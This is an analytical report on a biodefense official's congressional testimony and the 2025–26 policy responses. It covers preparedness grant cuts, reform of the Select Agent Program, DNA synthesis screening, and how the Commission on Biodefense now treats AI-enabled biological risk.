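The administration wanted states and localities to handle more of their own preparedness. George did not reject the idea, and in 2019 she had warned that federal help might not arrive in the first hours of an event. But she told the House in September 2025 that states "can't just turn on a dime" and would need time and money to take over.

A 2023 survey by Vanier's centre supports George. It covered 155 county emergency management agencies in 31 states with a Homeland Security programme. Nearly half of the agencies had fewer than five employees, and nearly half had received no briefing on the plans of the agencies that would lead the response to a food or farming emergency.

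Timothy Kennedy, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that FEMA had just announced $134 million in cuts to counterterrorism funding for major cities, $64 million of it from New York. When Kennedy asked what would happen if preparedness grants disappeared, George answered, "I think we're at risk of being attacked, period." She reasoned that foreign adversaries can learn where the country is weak from public plans to cut the grants. Adversaries might use such plans to decide when to attack, but she offered no evidence that any do. Her claim that states could not replace the money quickly is much easier to defend.

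House and Senate negotiators later complained, in the explanatory statement published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, that FEMA had withheld fiscal 2025 preparedness grants until the last week of the year. States still could not use the money nearly four months later. The negotiators told FEMA to give states full access within ten business days of the act becoming law.

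### Does George's position on the cuts hold together?

George has urged the government for years to close programmes that do not work, but she opposed the 2025 cuts because they came with no replacement in view. In her May 2025 address, she distinguished programmes from the needs they serve. Cities need a way to detect an attack and hospitals need to prepare for one, so she argued that if BioWatch or the Hospital Preparedness Program cannot do the job, the government should close it and spend the money on something that can. She warned that cutting without a replacement would merely shift costs to the states and perhaps eventually to the Defense Department. Her acceptance of CWMD's closure is consistent with this position. She also said that the Commission would take a call from Elon Musk about making biodefense more efficient.

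The principle is sound, but she gave little evidence about the cuts. She told the commissioners that the situation was changing too fast for specifics, then listed nine consequences "as of now" without naming the programmes or staff lost. Some of the nine cannot have been consequences of the cuts. For example, she listed the country still being unprepared for large biological events, but said in the same speech that it had never been adequately prepared.

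Kennedy was more specific in September, saying that the administration had cancelled hundreds of millions of dollars for vaccine development and had left FEMA and the federal health preparedness agency without permanent heads. The Department of Agriculture had also paused two funding agreements with an animal disease laboratory at Cornell University. The laboratory belongs to a national network that George considers underfunded, so the pause is a clear case of cutting something she wanted to keep.

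The administration defends its approach by citing efficiency, the shift of responsibility to the states and its own measures. Dale Strong, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, praised one of those measures, the National Farm Security Action Plan, for bringing together Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The Commission has asked for similar joint planning since 2015.

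More measures followed in 2026. *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures* (Edwards, 2026) reported in September that the Department of War and the National Institutes of Health had agreed to work on treatments and other defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and emerging diseases. The same month, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Homeland Security's science directorate had made biosurveillance one of its top three priorities. The directorate already tests detectors in the New York subway, and it plans to hire staff and add test sites, possibly in Austin, Miami and Seattle.

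Julie Brewer, the directorate's deputy under secretary, said it was developing its plans with Congress, the White House and other agencies. If the money arrives, it would be the reinvestment George asked for. But Wilkinson's report gives no sum, so it is too early to say whether the new spending will make up for what the government cut in 2025.

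## What has George said about biotechnology and AI, and what did George ask Congress to do?

George has warned Congress since at least 2019 that biotechnology is making biological weapons easier to develop, but she has said very little about AI in her testimony. Her fullest argument, from February 2023, is that rules built around a fixed list of dangerous pathogens protect the country less as more people learn to make or alter organisms. She asked Congress to overhaul those rules and require stricter checks on the sale of made-to-order DNA. The detailed statements on AI come from the Commission, which made AI a priority in 2026.

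### The warnings George passed on

When George discussed biotechnology in her October 2019 statement to the House, she mostly relayed what intelligence officials had said. The Director of National Intelligence had told Congress that year that the range of possible biological agents and the ability to develop them were growing. The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range forecasts for the government, had pointed to synthetic biology (designing and building biological parts or organisms) and genome editing (changing chosen stretches of an organism's genetic material). George cited no cases or studies of her own, so this part of her statement is only as strong as the intelligence agencies' judgement.

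George said that China and Russia hardly bothered to hide their push into advanced biotechnology, much of which is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and equipment can serve medicine or weapons. She put China's investment at about $12 billion between 2015 and 2020. That spending is some evidence of what China might be able to do, but not of what it intends, because a country interested only in new medicines would spend the money in much the same way.

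By May 2025 George was also worried that the United States was falling behind China. In an address to the commissioners, which the House Committee on Homeland Security later printed with her testimony, she said that China was investing tens of billions of dollars and that the United States was "about to be lapped", but she gave no American figure for comparison. She also said that "lone wolves" had worked out how to make some biological agents on their own. The only agent she had linked to recent incidents was ricin, a plant poison known long before modern biotechnology, so the example does not show that new technology has made attacks easier.

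### Why a list of pathogens protects less than it did

The Select Agent Program is the main federal safeguard against the misuse of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It regulates who may hold those on a fixed list, and the Department of Agriculture and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run it jointly. In her February 2023 statement, George argued that the protection it provides was gradually weakening.

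George argued that the programme, by keeping listed agents secure, stops attackers who can only get one from a laboratory. But the information and equipment for making pathogens from scratch have spread since the programme began. She added that advances in synthetic biology could let someone make a harmless, unlisted organism dangerous. An attacker who can do either does not need the regulated laboratories, so guarding their stocks prevents fewer attacks than it used to. George concluded that the programme risked becoming "increasingly irrelevant".

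The premises support only the weaker conclusion that guarding stocks does less good once there is another route to a weapon. Guarding them still matters as long as stealing or misusing an existing agent is easier than making a new one. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, for example, didn't need to make a new one. George gave no evidence of how many people could.

George's later testimony also suggests that old agents remain the greater worry, at least for farming. The agricultural attack she feared most would use a disease already present in the United States, such as anthrax or plague, and would require no synthetic biology. The programme is also limited in another way, because laboratory controls cannot remove a disease that occurs in nature.

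Her other criticisms of the programme are easier to accept. She said it does not address how to prevent human error or make sure that staff meet standards of safety and security awareness, and that it could be more open about lapses. In October 2019 she had told the House that the Army's main infectious disease laboratory was shut because it had failed to meet biosafety standards. The programme also leaves out some biological molecules that are not pathogens but that an attacker could use.

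George also thinks the rules can be so burdensome that scientists avoid research the country needs, with little or no gain in safety. Veterinary laboratories have a particular difficulty because a sample from a sick animal may contain a listed agent the laboratory never intended to hold. She wanted a process that helps laboratories fix problems instead of punishing them. That would probably encourage staff to report accidents, though a laboratory that ignores repeated warnings should still face a penalty.

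### Regulating agents by what they can do

One alternative is to regulate any organism or toxin with certain dangerous properties, such as spreading easily between people, whether or not it is on a list. George asked policymakers to weigh this kind of "dynamic" approach against the present static list, but she did not propose it outright.

Such rules would close the gap she described, but someone has to find out which properties an organism has. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist who testified beside her, said that scientists had no good computer tools for predicting exactly how a virus would behave from its genetic sequence. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, he added that they often had to do the experiment to find out. A regulator might therefore learn that an organism belonged under the rules only after a laboratory had made and studied it,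 whereas a scientist can check a list in a minute, though a list is cruder.

Broader rules could also increase the burden on laboratories, which would have to assess organisms that nobody regulates now. George did not explain how she would reconcile this with her complaint about red tape. Keeping the list as a minimum and adding a few clearly defined properties is probably the most workable answer, though it would still miss some organisms.

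George wanted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on research with potential for misuse, to examine the programme first. Congress had just written the board into law. The board would review the relevant laws and guidance, identify what causes lapses and which rules stifle research, and report to Congress and the two departments in charge. The administration would then overhaul the whole programme.

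George thinks the overhaul should focus less on securing stocks and more on controlling the spread of information, predicting how the threat will change and making security part of laboratory culture. Controlling information is the hardest of these to do well because scientists depend on open publication, including for vaccines and treatments. She did not say what she would restrict or who would decide.

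The Commission first asked for this review and overhaul in its 2015 Blueprint. In September 2025, George gave examples of the Commission's ideas that Congress and successive administrations had taken up, but did not include the Select Agent Program.

### Checking orders for DNA

George's other main requests in 2023 concerned companies that make DNA to order. To screen an order, a company compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. George asked Congress to direct the White House science office to write a stronger screening framework, with requirements for customers as well as companies. The Department of Health and Human Services would implement it with the Department of Commerce.

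She also wanted Congress to require anyone with a federal grant for work on synthesising DNA or RNA to buy from companies that screen orders and customers, keep records, and refuse and report orders when necessary. Agencies could enforce this fairly easily by withholding grants. The rule would not directly affect people who pay for their own DNA, and a terrorist is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Its main effect would be to give companies that want business from federally funded laboratories a good reason to screen.

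The government has tried something similar. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

Supporters were still asking Congress for a screening law in June 2026. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026), a separate body, reported that 69 AI and national security leaders had signed an open letter in favour of such legislation. In *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the companies' chief executives had warned Congress that AI was making biological weapons too easy to design and create. Their support may help the legislation, but they would bear little of the burden because the duty to screen would fall mainly on DNA companies.

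Of the measures George requested in 2023, screening DNA orders would do the most to address risks from AI, although her statement never mentions AI. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material. A DNA order is one point where a company can refuse to do that, whether a person or an AI model produced the design. The purchasing rule would help for the same reason, but only among federally funded buyers. An overhauled Select Agent Program could cover organisms designed with AI if it regulated organisms by their properties. None of these measures would regulate AI models themselves.

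Screening has trouble with unfamiliar sequences. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs failed to detect their sequences. A law that required today's methods would therefore soon be outdated. The Commission wants "adaptive" screening that changes with the technology, and wants to extend the checks to benchtop machines that make DNA and to laboratories that customers operate remotely.

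### Four words on AI

In her written statement of September 2025, George wrote only one general sentence on the subject, saying that technology had made it easier to turn biological agents into weapons. She did not say which technology or how. When Representative Timothy Kennedy asked her at the hearing about the Commission's 2024 Blueprint, she listed new threats, starting with "AI combined with bio", then the growing similarity between biology and chemistry, and the use of toxins in attacks.

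George said only those four words about AI that day. Kennedy was short of time and moved on to preparedness grants. George did not mention AI in her written answers afterwards, in the May 2025 address, or in her written statements of October 2019 and February 2023. The remark is too short to count as a position, but she added "as you all know", which suggests that she thought the subcommittee was already familiar with the danger.

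Other witnesses said more about AI, mainly as a tool for defence. Daniel Wims, the president of Alabama A&M University, told the subcommittee that universities had done a poor job of bringing agricultural scientists together with specialists in AI and cybersecurity. In written answers, Cristopher Young of Auburn University proposed a surveillance system that would use neural networks and suggested testing whether aerial or satellite-style imagery could reveal bird flu in poultry and dairy cattle.

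### The Commission takes up AI

On 4 June 2026 the Commission held a meeting entirely about AI. The programme, the Atlantic Council's *Pandora’s prompt* (2026), lists 11 speakers on four panels, with Donna Shalala and Tom Ridge opening the day. It does not list George as a speaker, although she was still the Commission's director.

Richard Johnson of OpenAI and Justin Taylor of Anthropic were to discuss where AI systems might help someone seeking a biological weapon, and how their companies' safeguards work. The panel on attackers included Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, and John Parachini of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Later panels covered defences beyond DNA screening, and the computing and automated research tools that AI relies on. Lala Qadir of Microsoft and Jonas Sandbrink, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, were on the last panel.

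In July the Commission made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program, the first addition since 2021. George sounded more hopeful about AI than she had in Congress. HSToday quoted her calling this "an incredibly exciting time for society" and urging the country to use advances in AI and biology for defence. In the same article, Shalala warned that AI might help attackers before it helped defenders, and Ridge said the federal government was not equipped for the pace of change.

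In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Science and Security Board, on which George sits, set the Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight and included the use of AI to design new pathogens among its concerns. The board's statement is collective and covers many dangers, so it does not establish what George herself thinks about AI.

In its July paper, the Commission asks for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and treatment, and for secure facilities to test models before release. It also wants tools that can trace AI-generated sequences and help investigators tell them from natural ones. These tools would help with attribution, but probably less than the Commission hopes. In 2023 the chair of the full House committee asked George and four other witnesses whether a genetic sequence could show if a pandemic had begun naturally or in a laboratory. None thought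 it could show this with certainty. George compared a sequence to a fingerprint, one piece of evidence that investigators have to combine with others.

The shortage of shared data that limits NBIC would also limit AI surveillance. George told the House in 2023 that she thought some health officials were still sending data by fax, so it would be sensible to pay for better connections between existing systems first.

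The July paper is also much less specific than George's 2023 testimony. She named the laws to amend and the departments responsible, often with a deadline, so congressional staff could have started drafting from her statement. The paper gives no sums or deadlines and assigns no work to a particular agency.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites OpenAI's announcements of its own products to support the claim that specialised models work faster and more cheaply than any earlier method. The Commission also recommends that federal agencies get access to advanced commercial models. AI companies know their systems better than anyone, but their claims deserve some care because they stand to gain from that recommendation.

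### Does AI help people who are not experts?

The Commission's main evidence on this question is a sentence about controlled trials of "uplift", its term for how much more harm a person could do with AI than without it. The Commission reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had access to a leading AI model. It adds that "that gap closed" within months as new models appeared, but does not make clear which gap it means.

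The sentence has no reference, so readers cannot check how many people took part, what help the comparison group had or who judged the plans. The paper later calls for uplift trials with meaningful baselines, and there it cites the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a 2025 set of virology questions. The test can show how well a model answers those questions, but not what a beginner could do with the answers.

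Even if the trials were well run, someone with a better plan would still have to obtain materials, carry out difficult laboratory work and find out whether the result behaves as intended before they had a weapon. If, as Imperiale testified, experts often have to run an experiment to learn how a virus behaves, a beginner with good written advice would still face a serious practical obstacle at that last step.

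But he was speaking in 2023, about viruses in general, and AI has improved greatly since then. The Commission says that biological design tools can now predict how genetic changes will affect an organism, but it does not say how reliable those predictions are. Its evidence is good enough to take seriously the idea that AI improves planning, but does not show that a non-expert with AI could complete the work.

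Congress can act on George's request for DNA screening without settling that question, because screening would also guard against people who never use AI. The case for regulating the models depends much more on the answer. In July, the Commission noted that no federal framework required AI developers to assess biological risks before releasing a model. It asked for investment in testing but did not ask Congress to make the tests compulsory.
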